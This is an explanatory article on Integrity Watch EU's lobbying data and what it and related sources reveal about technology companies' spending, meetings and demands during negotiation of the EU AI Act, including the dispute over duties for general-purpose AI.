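# Integrity Watch EU and the tracking of Big Tech lobbying on the EU AI Act

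## What is Integrity Watch EU, and what can its data show?

Integrity Watch EU is a free website where anyone can look up who lobbies the institutions of the European Union. Transparency International EU (TI EU), the Brussels office of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, runs it. The site combines the records of lobby meetings that European Commission officials and Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) publish, the entries lobbying organisations make in the EU's official register, and the side jobs MEPs declare. It helps trace lobbying on laws including the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

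Three institutions make EU laws. *Lobbying in the EU*, by Ridao Martín and Araguàs Galcerà, explains that only the Commission, the EU's executive, may propose legislation. The Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of the governments of the 27 member states, then each work out a position on the proposal. It becomes law only if both accept the same text, which they usually reach in trilogues, closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. Within Parliament, one MEP, the rapporteur, leads the work on a given law, and shadow rapporteurs follow it for the other political groups.

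The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, Parliament agreed its own in June 2023, and the trilogues produced a deal in December 2023. A company that wanted a lighter law therefore had to persuade Commission officials before April 2021, national governments and MEPs over the next two years, and a small group of negotiators at the end. How much of this lobbying researchers can now reconstruct depends on which of those people had to publish their meetings at the time.

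### From side jobs to lobby meetings

TI EU launched the site on 13 October 2014 with a single dataset, the outside incomes of MEPs. Pop (2014) reported the first result, that MEPs together earned between €5.8 million and €18.3 million a year on top of their salaries. The Commission began to publish its top officials' lobby meetings at the end of that year, but spread them over more than 90 web pages, according to *Integrity Watch EU at 10* (2024) by Raphaël Kergueno, the TI EU policy officer responsible for the platform's data work. TI EU collected the meetings in one searchable table. By June 2015 officials had declared more than 4,300 meetings. According to TI EU's first count, reported in IPS's *Corporate Interests Dominate Lobbying With EU Policy-Makers* (2015), over 75 percent were with corporate lobbyists and 18 percent with non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Google was already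 among the most active lobbyists.

TI EU added MEPs' meetings later, on 30 June 2020. There were 8,300 to show, and two-thirds of MEPs had published none, according to Agence Europe's *Only 32% of MEPs reported meetings with lobbies*. In 2022 the Commission put its own meetings into one machine-readable file, which TI EU had long campaigned for, and TI EU rebuilt the Commission section using that file. A new version of the site in April 2025 introduced automatic daily updates for nearly all its tools. In May 2026 TI EU added a tool for exploring the lobbying organisations.

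The site lists the KR Foundation, the Adessium Foundation and the Waverly Street Foundation as its current funders. Earlier money came from the Open Society Initiative for Europe and the EU's Internal Security Fund, so the EU has helped pay for a tool that monitors its own officials.

### The four datasets

| Dataset | Who reports | What a record contains | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission meetings | Commissioners, their personal staff (cabinets) and senior officials; since 2025 all managers | Date, host, policy portfolio, subject, organisation | Daily |
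| EU lobbyists | The lobbying organisations | Identity, interests represented, spending and income, staff, links to other organisations | Daily |
| MEP meetings | MEPs and their assistants | MEP, organisation, subject, sometimes the law concerned | Daily |
| MEP incomes | MEPs | Side activities and what they pay | Monthly |

The second dataset comes from the Transparency Register, which Parliament and the Commission set up together in 2011. Registration was voluntary at first. A 2021 agreement brought in the Council and made the register "mandatory", although an organisation may still lobby without registering if it accepts losing certain kinds of access, above all meetings with Commissioners. The register has grown fast as the institutions have attached more conditions to it. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, counted 17,269 organisations in April 2026, of which 47% were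 companies and business associations and 27% were NGOs. In 2025 alone, 4,112 organisations joined, compared with only hundreds a year in earlier years.

All of this data is self-reported. In 2015, TI EU found hundreds of meaningless register entries, including organisations that claimed to spend more than €100 million on EU lobbying. Integrity Watch EU accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of what officials and lobbyists enter, and asks users to confirm any figure they use on the institution's page.

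Suppose a user wants to trace Google. The lobbyists section is the natural start, since the company's register entry gives its declared budget, its staff, its fields of interest and the associations to which it belongs. Those associations deserve a search of their own, because a trade body can argue a member's case in a meeting that the member does not attend. (A user who filters the register for American organisations will not find Google at all. Its entry gives Ireland as its base, and the register allows a company to name a subsidiary's address instead of its headquarters.)

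Integrity Watch EU's *Commission Meetings* section covers three Commissions, and the relevant one for the AI Act is the first von der Leyen Commission (2019–2024). Clicking on Google's name shows only its meetings, each with a date, host and subject, and further clicks narrow the list to one official or portfolio. The user has to read the subject lines to find meetings about the AI Act. A meeting on "AI regulation" is easy to classify, but one on "digital policy" may or may not concern the Act. The MEP section takes more work because MEPs write the same company's name in different ways, so the user has to try each spelling.

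Integrity Watch EU also counts each organisation at a meeting separately, which affects every total drawn from its data. If Google, Microsoft and a trade association meet one Commissioner together, the Commission has held one meeting, but the platform counts three. Kergueno (2025) explains in *New data, more corporate access?* that the platform splits meetings this way because it measures each organisation's access to decision-makers. The method works for comparing lobbyists, but it is a poor guide to how many conversations took place, and it counts a seat at a crowded roundtable the same as a private hour with a Commissioner. TI EU remarked in 2015 that the Commission often met civil society at large roundtables, which suggests that the NGO share of the total, though low, may still overstate the access NGOs had.

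The data show clearly how concentrated access is. Of the 27,523 Commission meetings between December 2024 and late April 2026, 500 organisations accounted for 47%, and NGOs took part in 16%. Of the 100 organisations with the most access, 84 represented corporate interests. Kergueno acknowledges that none of this proves influence. An official can meet a company ten times and still turn it down.

### Who had to publish, and since when

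For the Commission's first ten years of disclosure, only Commissioners, their cabinets and the directors-general who head its departments had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency* puts this group at around 400 people, and TI EU described it in 2015 as the top one percent of officials. Directors and heads of unit, who run much of the detailed work on a law, did not have to disclose their meetings.

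The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) closed much of that gap. It was adopted on 4 December 2024 and applies to meetings from 1 January 2025. It requires every official in a management post, down to head of unit, to meet only registered lobbyists. Within two weeks of a meeting, the official must publish its date, place and subject, their own name and function, and the name of the organisation. Minutes are due in the same period and must cover the main points raised and the positions expressed, but the record does not name the individual lobbyists.

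Integrity Watch EU recorded 5,813 meetings between the start of the new Commission in December 2024 and early April 2025, against 2,183 in a similar period of the previous mandate. Most of the rise probably came from the requirement for some 1,100 more officials to report, and the first pandemic lockdowns in spring 2020 will have held down the earlier total, so the increase is not good evidence of a surge in lobbying.

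Of the 5,813 meetings, 492 mentioned digital policy. Kergueno includes both the AI Act and enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in that category. The figure is approximate because the Commission stopped sorting its meetings by topic in 2024. TI EU now has to search for words in the subject lines, so it misses meetings whose subject lines are vague.

The European Parliament's first rules, from 2019, said that rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs "shall" publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists for each report they handle, but only that other MEPs "should". In December 2022, in the scandal known as Qatargate, Belgian police arrested a vice-president of Parliament, among others, on suspicion that Qatar and Morocco had paid for influence there. MEPs voted for a package of reforms in response in September 2023. According to the European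 Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*, the package extended the publication requirement to all MEPs and to meetings with representatives of non-EU countries. It also required MEPs to attach to their reports a list of the outside parties who had given them ideas or suggestions.

*MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* (Porche, 2025) found more than 30,000 published meetings in the first year after the 2024 election, 314% more than in a similar period of the previous mandate. By April 2026 the count had reached 63,518, almost as many as the 64,151 for the entire previous mandate.

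The AI Act was nearly finished by the time these disclosure duties took effect. Only top Commission officials had to publish their meetings while the Commission wrote its proposal, and MEPs without a leading role did not have to disclose theirs while Parliament worked out its position. The 2023 reform came three months after Parliament adopted that position, so it can have covered only the final stretch of the trilogues. The wider Commission rule came a year after the deal. Any count of lobby meetings on the AI Act from those years is therefore a minimum, and a gap in a company's record does not mean that it held no meetings. Comparisons between the meetings of 2021 and those of 2025 need the same care, because different sets of people were reporting.

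The older records also lack minutes, which became compulsory only in 2025. They give a meeting's subject, but anyone who wants to know what a company asked for during the negotiations has to obtain documents through freedom-of-information requests.

### What the records leave out

The widest gap is the Council. It joined the register in 2021, but its accompanying decision deals with lobbyists' contacts with its secretariat, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency register*. Much of the bargaining happens among diplomats at the permanent representations, the member states' embassies to the EU. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes lobby transparency deal that includes Council* describes a Council legal opinion that these representations are not part of the Council and that EU-level transparency rules cannot cover them.

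Agence Europe's *Agreement between EU institutions on a mandatory European transparency register* reported that several governments have voluntarily declared that their representations will apply the register's conditions while their country chairs the Council and for the six months before. The Permanent Representation of Denmark to the EU, for example, promised that its ambassador and deputy would meet only registered lobbyists throughout 2025, and it lists their meetings on its website. That commitment covers two diplomats from one country for one year, but the Council's position on the AI Act came out of talks among 27 governments, for which Integrity Watch EU has no dataset.

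The Commission's meeting records have gaps because some meetings are exempt from disclosure. The 2024 decision excludes spontaneous meetings, purely private or social ones, and meetings with national authorities, political parties and most foreign governments. It also excludes meetings held in response to a "direct and specific" request from the Commission for facts, data or expertise. This last exemption could cover many meetings, since officials drafting a technical law regularly ask companies for expertise. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) combined Integrity Watch EU's meeting records with a freedom-of-information request to study the "omnibus" that cut back EU sustainability law. It found that the Commission had replaced a public consultation with a closed roundtable, where business interests made up at least two-thirds of 110 organisations. It also found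 that the Commission had used a loophole in the disclosure rules to keep the agenda, participants and minutes unpublished. The Commission disputes the report (Verstl, 2026, *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker*).

Parliament's rules leave more to each MEP's discretion. They cover only scheduled meetings, not conversations in corridors or at receptions. They advise but do not require MEPs to meet only registered lobbyists, and Porche found meetings with unregistered American conservative groups, including the Heritage Foundation.

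Even where a meeting does appear, the record may contain little detail. One of the most common subjects MEPs enter is "exchange of views", which could describe any meeting. For around half of the meetings, MEPs type in the organisation's name by hand instead of selecting it from the register. TI EU found itself listed under its official name, "Transparency International liaison office to the EU", but also as "Transparency International EU" and "Transparency International". A computer matching thousands of names cannot reliably recognise such variants as the same office, so Integrity Watch EU does not combine MEP meetings with the register as it does Commission meetings. Users cannot reliably sort MEPs' meetings by type of lobbyist or by budget without cleaning the names first.

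A year after the 2024 election, 88 MEPs, about one in eight, had not declared a single meeting. Porche thinks they more likely failed to report meetings than met nobody, and the pattern across political groups supports his view. Every member of the Greens/EFA group had published meetings, while nearly 40% of the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group and the non-attached members had not. MEPs who ignore the duty to report risk little, and Porche describes penalties such as reprimands as unfit for purpose.

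These habits bias the record. Political groups whose MEPs publish their meetings conscientiously will look more heavily lobbied than groups whose MEPs do not, and a company that mostly meets conscientious publishers will look more active than a rival that mostly meets other MEPs. Counts of meetings per political group are the least trustworthy numbers the site can produce.

### Side jobs and related tools

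The MEP incomes section lists MEPs' declared side activities, which show who else pays them. Combined with meeting records, which show who asked for an MEP's attention, these declarations could reveal, for example, that a lawmaker who amended a technology law also advised a technology company. The section holds 1,822 side activities for the 2019–2024 mandate, in which Parliament negotiated the AI Act. The declared amounts have often been rough. Transparency International EU's *EU Integrity Watch reveals the highest outside earners in the European Parliament* explains that MEPs reported their income in monthly bands, most often €1,001 to €5,000, so the upper end of the first estimate, in 2014, was three times the lower end. No known finding about lobbying on the AI Act relies on these declarations.

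Two other free tools cover overlapping material, and much of what researchers have established about lobbying on the AI Act comes from them. LobbyFacts uses the same register entries and the Commission's high-level meetings, but it also keeps old versions of the entries, back to February 2012, which it says are no longer available anywhere else. This makes it the better choice for questions such as how a company's lobbying budget has changed. Parltrack is an independent project that scrapes Parliament's website and sorts the results by MEP and by law. For example, Parltrack's *41 Amendments of Daniel FREUND related to 2023/2095(REG)* shows the changes that one MEP sought in the post-Qatargate reform. (Freund had presented Integrity Watch EU's findings for TI EU in 2015, before his election.) Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy,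 used Parltrack rather than Integrity Watch EU to count MEPs' meetings on AI, although both tools depend on what MEPs chose to publish. Utrecht University's *Lobbying in Europe*, a downloadable dataset of MEP meetings from 2019 onwards, is suited to statistical work.

Integrity Watch also has national versions. In 2024 it had 19 versions covering 17 countries, with more than 70 datasets on lobbying, officials' financial interests, public procurement and political finance, and TI EU expected six more sites in the Balkans. In principle, national sites could fill part of the gap left by the Council by showing which companies lobbied ministries at home before those ministries took a position in Brussels. But these sites can only collect what is disclosed, and Ridao Martín and Araguàs Galcerà point out that most member states do not regulate lobbying at all.

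## How much did technology companies spend, and whom did they meet, while the AI Act was negotiated?

Midway through the negotiations, technology companies and their associations declared about €113 million a year in EU lobbying costs. Business lobbyists accounted for 56% of the AI meetings that MEPs had published by January 2023, and for 87% of the AI meetings counted for senior Commission officials later that year. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated all three figures, using the Transparency Register for spending and Parltrack for the MEP meetings.

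Little published work on AI Act lobbying credits Integrity Watch EU by name. The platform's main contribution is a TI EU study from February 2021, which describes the access companies had two months before the Commission proposed the law.

### Access before the proposal

Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues (2021), in *Deep pockets, open doors*, used Integrity Watch EU extensively to study Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. They combined records of Commission and MEP meetings with Transparency Register entries and lobbying records from France, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Top officials of the Juncker Commission (2014–2019) held 3,363 meetings on digital issues, 84% of them with companies and business associations. Under von der Leyen, 75% of 1,212 meetings were with business.

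Much of that fall may come from how the study defines digital policy. The von der Leyen figure combines three portfolios, including Commissioner Věra Jourová's, Values and Transparency. Her meetings on subjects such as disinformation and AI were 44% corporate and 39% civil society, a much more even split than in her colleagues' meetings. Without her meetings, the business share is roughly 80%.

The study also misstates the end date of its Commission and Parliament data as 1 February 2020. It reports that COVID-19 was a subject of 15% of Commission meetings in 2020, and one of its notes dates the Commission data to November of that year. Its total of 12,794 MEP meetings also suggests a later date, since Integrity Watch EU had only 8,300 on record at the end of June 2020.

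Of those 12,794 meetings, 153 (1.2%) were with the five companies. Google had 50, Facebook 40, Microsoft 28, Apple 18 and Amazon 17. AI was already one of the main subjects, alongside the Digital Services Act and a proposal on police access to electronic evidence. Kergueno and colleagues call this amount of lobbying "modest", but they draw no overall conclusion because 52% of MEPs had published no meetings and many digital laws had yet to reach Parliament.

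The five companies declared membership of 66 organisations, from digital trade bodies to think tanks and energy associations. These organisations had 1,152 meetings with top officials of the Juncker Commission, while the companies themselves had about 540. The two figures should not be added together as "Big Tech meetings", because a solar power association with Google among its members does not necessarily argue Google's case. However, 40% of the organisations' meetings dealt with the digital single market.

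Companies could also influence the Act through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up in June 2018 and whose advice heavily shaped the first draft. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for CEO, found that nearly half of the group's 52 experts represented businesses, including Google and IBM. Nine of the academics and civil society members had funding ties to Big Tech. One of them, Andrea Renda, held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe throughout his time in the group. Renda has said he saw no conflict of interest, and the Commission did not consider the ties serious enough to exclude anyone.

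Funding does not prove that an expert took a company's side. But the group's business members could argue over the wording of its advice from the inside, a kind of access that counts of lobby meetings do not measure. One of the academics, the ethics professor Thomas Metzinger, complained that the group had deleted its "red lines", the principles it was supposed to treat as non-negotiable.

### What the sector declared

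Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) and LobbyControl, a German non-profit that tracks lobbying, have added up the digital industry's declared lobbying budgets every two years since 2021. *The lobby network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) gave the first total, and *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (CEO, 2023) gave the second. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reported the third, and TechCentral.ie (2025) gave the number of organisations it covered.

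| Year of count | Declared annual spending | Organisations counted | Largest declared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €97 million | 612 | Google, €5.75 million |
| 2023 | €113 million | 651 | Meta, €8 million |
| 2025 | €151 million | 733 | Meta, €10 million |

Organisations update their budgets once a year, so the figures can be one or two years old. The 2021 total therefore mostly covers spending before the AI Act existed, and the 2025 total covers spending after the political deal. The 2023 total fits the negotiations best, but it includes all EU lobbying by these organisations, and the register does not show what anyone spent on a single law. The companies were also lobbying on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms, in the same years.

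Bank and colleagues built the first total by searching the register for companies and groups interested in the digital economy, and found 1,277. They kept those that sell digital goods or services, removed most consultancies and banks, and added companies the search had missed. Their count of 612 includes 69 companies from other sectors, such as Bayer and Bosch, but the €97 million excludes those companies' budgets.

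Most organisations declare a range instead of an exact sum, and the researchers used the lowest value in that range. A company that declares between €100,000 and €199,999 counts as €100,000, although it may have spent almost twice that. The only exception is the bottom range, from zero to €9,999, for which they used the midpoint. CEO followed the same rule in 2023.

A total based on the lowest values is a low estimate if the entries are truthful, but some are not, and a few absurdly high declarations can make the total too high. In 2025 CEO and LobbyControl complained to the register's secretariat about suspicious budgets across all industries. According to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 corporate lobby league* (2026), the complaint led to changes worth €47.7 million. About 95% of that sum came from reducing or removing entries that were too high, and only €2.45 million from raising entries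 that were too low.

Consultancy fees make spending more uncertain because sources differ on whether a company's declared budget already includes them. The five big companies paid 26 consultancies and law firms between €3 million and nearly €8 million a year, which Kergueno and colleagues describe as an addition to the companies' lobbying footprint. Bank and colleagues instead treat such fees as part of a company's declared budget, and calculate that Google spent almost a quarter of its budget on 12 consultancies.

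Declared spending rose by more than half between 2021 and 2025, while the number of organisations rose by about a fifth. Inflation accounts for some of the difference, but the largest companies raised their budgets much faster than prices rose. Apple doubled its declared spending from €3.5 million in 2020 to €7 million in 2022, and Meta increased its spending from €5.5 million to €8 million. Together they account for €6 million of the €16 million increase between the first two counts.

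A lower figure, €73 million, appeared in 2026 because LobbyControl counted only the 23 biggest tech spenders, each of which declares at least €1 million a year. Spending at that level has risen by 57.8% since 2020. On the same basis, the finance industry declared €66.75 million and the energy industry €52 million, so tech companies spend the most, but not by a wide margin.

### Members of Parliament

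Schyns used a Parltrack scrape to identify 1,012 meetings about AI, with 551 different lobbyists, among the 35,287 lobby meetings that MEPs had published by 16 January 2023. Companies accounted for 391 of these meetings and trade associations for 174, together 56% of the total. Civil society groups accounted for about 13%, academics and think tanks together for about 13%, and public bodies for 15%. The remaining 4% could not be classified.

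Google had the most meetings (28), followed by BEUC, the European consumer organisation (18), and Microsoft (14). Two digital rights groups, European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch, were also in the top ten. Business dominated in Parliament more than this ranking suggests, because so many companies and associations had meetings, among them the German manufacturers Siemens (12) and Bosch (9). Google, Microsoft and Meta together had 52, only about 5% of all the AI meetings. BEUC, European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch together had 38, nearly 30% of the civil society total, and few other civil society groups had meetings.

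Corporate Europe Observatory repeated its analysis with data scraped on 12 October 2023. *Byte by byte* reports 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to that date, of which 185, or 67%, were with companies and trade associations. Civil society's share had fallen to about one in ten. MEPs held 225 of the 277 meetings before Parliament voted on its position in June. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was among the top lobbyists for the first time, with seven meetings.

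The second count stops two months before the final deal, so it misses the end of the trilogues. Because the two counts overlap in early January 2023, adding them would count some meetings twice.

Both counts come from a keyword search. CEO looked for "artificial intelligence" and similar phrases, in several languages, in each meeting's title and its field for related files. The search misses meetings with vague titles and includes meetings about AI that were unrelated to the Act. The first count also starts in 2019, well before the Act was proposed. It is hard to say whether these errors favour business or civil society.

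CEO then classified the lobbyists by hand, using public information about them. The labels are sensible, but they show little about who funds whom. A think tank that takes money from Google would normally count as research. The industry category includes companies that buy AI systems and may want stricter duties for the companies that build them. DigitalEurope (2026), a trade association, objects to CEO's descriptions of it as representing only or primarily Big Tech. Its members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, but also Bayer and Airbus. The 56% and 67% figures measure the access of business as a whole, not of Big Tech alone.

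Voluntary reporting is probably the biggest weakness in these counts. Even among the MEPs who had to publish their meetings, some did so only after Schyns contacted them. Two others, Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison, who followed the AI Act for the far-right Identity and Democracy group, published nothing even then, and neither did anyone else in their group.

The missing meetings may well have made civil society's share look larger than it was. The Greens and the Left held nearly half of all published meetings with civil society, but only 13% of those with industry. The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61% of the industry meetings and 23% of those with civil society. Porche found in 2025 that the Greens published their meetings more diligently than other groups. If that was already true during the negotiations, the counts overrepresent a group that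 met civil society relatively often.

### The top of the Commission

The imbalance was greater in meetings with senior Commission officials. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 such meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 (87%) were with companies and trade associations, 12 (12%) with civil society, and one with academics and research institutes. Google alone had ten meetings with Commissioners and their cabinets, almost as many as all civil society organisations together. The meetings peaked in June and July, just after Parliament settled its position, which suggests that lobbyists expected the Commission to influence the trilogues and not merely to mediate.

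Part of the gap between the Commission and Parliament arises because the MEP count includes public bodies, while the Commission count has no such category. Excluding public bodies and unclassified lobbyists raises the business share of MEPs' meetings up to January 2023 from 56% to 69%, still well below the Commission's 87%.

A few months later, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gave a lower figure for 2023, stating that 78% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests. It published no counts with this percentage and did not explain the change. The figures probably differ because *Byte by byte* appeared during the trilogues, while the later article could cover the whole year.

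However, timing alone could explain the difference only if officials began meeting business much less often. For the share to fall from 84 out of 97 to 78%, they would have needed to hold at least 11 more meetings, even if none was with business. If half of the later meetings were with business, they would have needed about 30. CEO may instead have searched for different keywords or defined "corporate interests" more narrowly than "industry and trade associations". Nobody can tell without the underlying list, so the safest statement is that business had roughly four-fifths to nine-tenths of the meetings.

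EU rules set no target for the share of meetings that should go to business. Juncker had asked officials for "an appropriate balance and representativeness" in consultations but gave no numbers. Most of the organisations that would have to obey the AI Act are companies, so officials had good reason to see many of them. Business lobbyists also outnumber campaigners in Brussels, so even an official who accepted every meeting request would see more of them than campaigners.

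Bank and colleagues found that business accounted for 202 of the Commission's 271 lobby contacts on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (75%), while NGOs, consumer organisations and trade unions accounted for 19%. By this rough comparison, a business share of 78% on AI would be ordinary and 87% would be high, so the discrepancy between CEO's two figures matters.

Thierry Breton, the Commissioner for the internal market, presented the AI Act with his colleague Margrethe Vestager. Bank and colleagues took the record of his lobby contacts from Integrity Watch EU, one of the few times CEO and LobbyControl credit the platform. By mid-June 2021, 111 of his 132 contacts (84%) had been with companies and business associations. These contacts covered his whole portfolio, not only AI.

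In 2023 Breton met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to announce a voluntary "AI Pact" for the period before the law took effect. Pichai met three Commissioners in a single day. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, toured Brussels and several national capitals, and Microsoft's president visited the Commission a month after Pichai. Such visits add only a few entries to a count of meetings, but few campaign groups could meet the same people at short notice.

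### National capitals

Nobody has produced a comparable count for the governments that negotiated in the Council, although companies were talking to them. According to minutes that Schyns obtained, Facebook told Breton's cabinet in October 2021 that it was in touch with member states about the AI Act.

The national registers in *Deep pockets, open doors* give some idea of how common this was before the Act. In Ireland, where several of the big companies have their European headquarters, lobbyists must file a return every few months on their contacts with public officials. The five companies filed 235 returns, 36% of which concerned EU laws and policies. For Google, the share was 54%. In France, the companies declared 99 lobbying activities, 29 of which related to the EU.

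The best figures on lobbying over the AI Act itself concern two European start-ups. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that LobbyControl traced 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer, and German ministers and state secretaries from June to November 2023, at least one of them with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Mistral AI, a French developer, was just over two months old when its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department in charge of the AI Act. Its representatives also had dinner with President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace. Of these contacts, Integrity Watch EU can show only the meeting with Viola.

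## What did the lobbyists ask for, and did the AI Act change as they wished?

Technology companies wanted the AI Act to put duties on businesses that use AI for risky purposes, not on the companies that build general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT. But the law that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 places duties on the makers of these models too. For most models, these duties are lighter than Parliament had wanted, and companies can in some cases decide for themselves whether a system counts as high-risk.

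### How the demands came to light

The meeting records from the negotiations rarely show what a lobbyist wanted, but researchers can use the dates and names in them to file freedom-of-information requests for the minutes, emails and position papers. These requests rely on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public access to documents "drawn up or received" by EU institutions, as Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* explains.

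Schyns used such requests to obtain Commission minutes and company papers from 2021 and 2022, and got Council documents through Sweden's permanent representation. In 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers from the Swedish government that companies had sent to member states during the trilogues. Sweden's files fortunately reveal some lobbying of the Council, but they would not show what a company said privately in Paris or Berlin.

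The public cannot use these requests to find out what lobbyists told MEPs, so it depends on MEPs who choose to talk. One is Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, who told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT to her and asked for "flexibility", and that members of Microsoft's ethics team had argued for voluntary commitments. There is therefore much less evidence of what lobbyists asked of Parliament than of what they asked of the Commission, although MEPs disclosed far more meetings on AI than the Commission did.

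### Who should answer for general-purpose AI?

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. It placed almost no duties on the maker of a spam filter, but it classed a system for screening job applicants as high-risk and required it to pass an assessment before sale. General-purpose AI fits this scheme badly because it has no single use. Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, and the tool rejects women. The firm chose the use, but only OpenAI knows how it trained the model and can retrain it.

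The Commission at first saw no need to mention general-purpose AI. France, which chaired the Council in early 2022, proposed that makers of such systems should meet some of the high-risk requirements themselves. Council minutes from May 2022 show that some governments welcomed the idea and others wanted to leave general-purpose AI out of the law.

Google objected in public and in private, arguing in a July 2022 paper to the Commission that general-purpose systems are not themselves high-risk and that their makers would find some requirements difficult or impossible to meet. Microsoft told the Czech government, the next to chair the Council, that the Act needed no separate section on general-purpose AI, because a maker cannot comply with high-risk rules without knowing what its system will be used for. DigitalEurope wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities by contract. BSA, a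 software industry association that Microsoft founded, urged the EU to reject the proposals altogether. The US government made much the same case that autumn in a "non-paper", an informal diplomatic document.

Smaller companies had reason to want the opposite, since any duty the model's maker escaped could fall on them. The European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign BSA's letter, and that it had advised them not to. Allied for Startups, another group, signed the letter. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The group says it forms its positions with its member associations, and that many European start-ups would also have faced the new duties.

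OpenAI's demands are unusually well documented because TIME magazine published its lobbying paper in full. According to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), OpenAI staff first met Commission officials in June 2022, when they worried that the law would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September they sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper. In it, OpenAI accepted that customers could use GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for high-risk purposes, but denied that this made GPT-3 itself high-risk.

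In the paper, OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It thought labelling rules would be enough. It asked for exceptions in education and employment, such as for software that drafts job descriptions. It also asked for permission to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a long official assessment.

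Perrigo contrasts this with the public calls for regulation by OpenAI's Sam Altman. The two may be consistent, since Altman had called for licences for the most powerful systems, and GPT-3 was no longer among them by 2023. His May 2023 warning that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply is harder to reconcile with those calls, though he withdrew it within days. OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

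In its position of December 2022, the Council left the Commission to decide later, in a separate legal act, which high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI. The companies had gained a delay but had not yet won, because the Council kept the principle that makers of such AI could have duties.

### Parliament's answer

MEPs' initial positions differed widely. The Greens and the Left wanted to class every system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The liberal Renew group wanted the original makers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The conservative ECR group wanted to exempt general-purpose systems unless someone adapted them for a particular use.

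In March 2023, Parliament's lead negotiators suggested treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament dropped that idea in its June position and instead created a new category, "foundation models", whose makers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of models that generate text or images would also have to make clear that the output came from AI.

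Researchers disagree about whether Parliament's June text gave the companies what they wanted. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who read OpenAI's paper for Perrigo, concluded that "They got what they asked for." (Perrigo calls Parliament's position the "final text" of the law, but the trilogues had yet to begin.) *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Peking University, traces the successive drafts and describes the June text as a defeat for the American companies, because Parliament added duties and refused exemptions for open-source models.

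Chander is right about OpenAI, which escaped the high-risk label and told TIME that it supported the new category. Wang is right about Google and Microsoft, whose main demand in 2022 was that makers should have no such duties. Wang's case is weaker on OpenAI's white paper, which the thesis dates to May 2023 and treats as part of that spring's failed lobbying. OpenAI had sent the paper eight months earlier, before Parliament settled its position.

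Digital rights groups wanted the law to go further. Chander complained that Parliament's text covered general-purpose AI only to a limited extent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had also pressed for duties on the makers of general-purpose AI. Open-source developers worried instead that rules written for large companies would apply to people who share their models for free. In July 2023, GitHub and Hugging Face, which host open-source software and models, joined the German non-profit LAION and others in asking for clearer exemptions and for duties in proportion to the model. Some critics of Big Tech's power agreed on this point with companies that wanted a lighter law.

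### The fight in the trilogues

Once the trilogues began, most American companies argued less about whether model makers should have duties than about which makers should have them and what those duties should be. Google wanted the law to cover only the most capable models, and only when deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft accepted technical documentation but wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Both wanted to limit transparency rules to images, audio and video, which would have excluded chatbot text. Along with Meta, they also opposed requirements to disclose copyrighted training material and report on environmental impact.

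Meta sent member states a 134-page table in the format the negotiators were using. The first three columns gave the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council. The fourth, where negotiators would enter the agreed text, contained "Meta's suggestion". An official short of time could copy the wording into a draft. Few campaign groups have the staff to produce a similar table.

The US government sent a second non-paper in August 2023 proposing its own edits. One would have required the experts who check foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent.

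Microsoft updated its position on 13 October, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for the most capable models. In its new paper, Microsoft asked them to focus on exactly those models. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a clear sign of inside knowledge. That is plausible, but Parliament had been discussing tiers since the spring, so Microsoft could have guessed where the talks were heading. According to Wang, Microsoft also used the paper to propose distinguishing advanced models from ordinary ones by the amount of computation. Google asked negotiators to reject the top tier.

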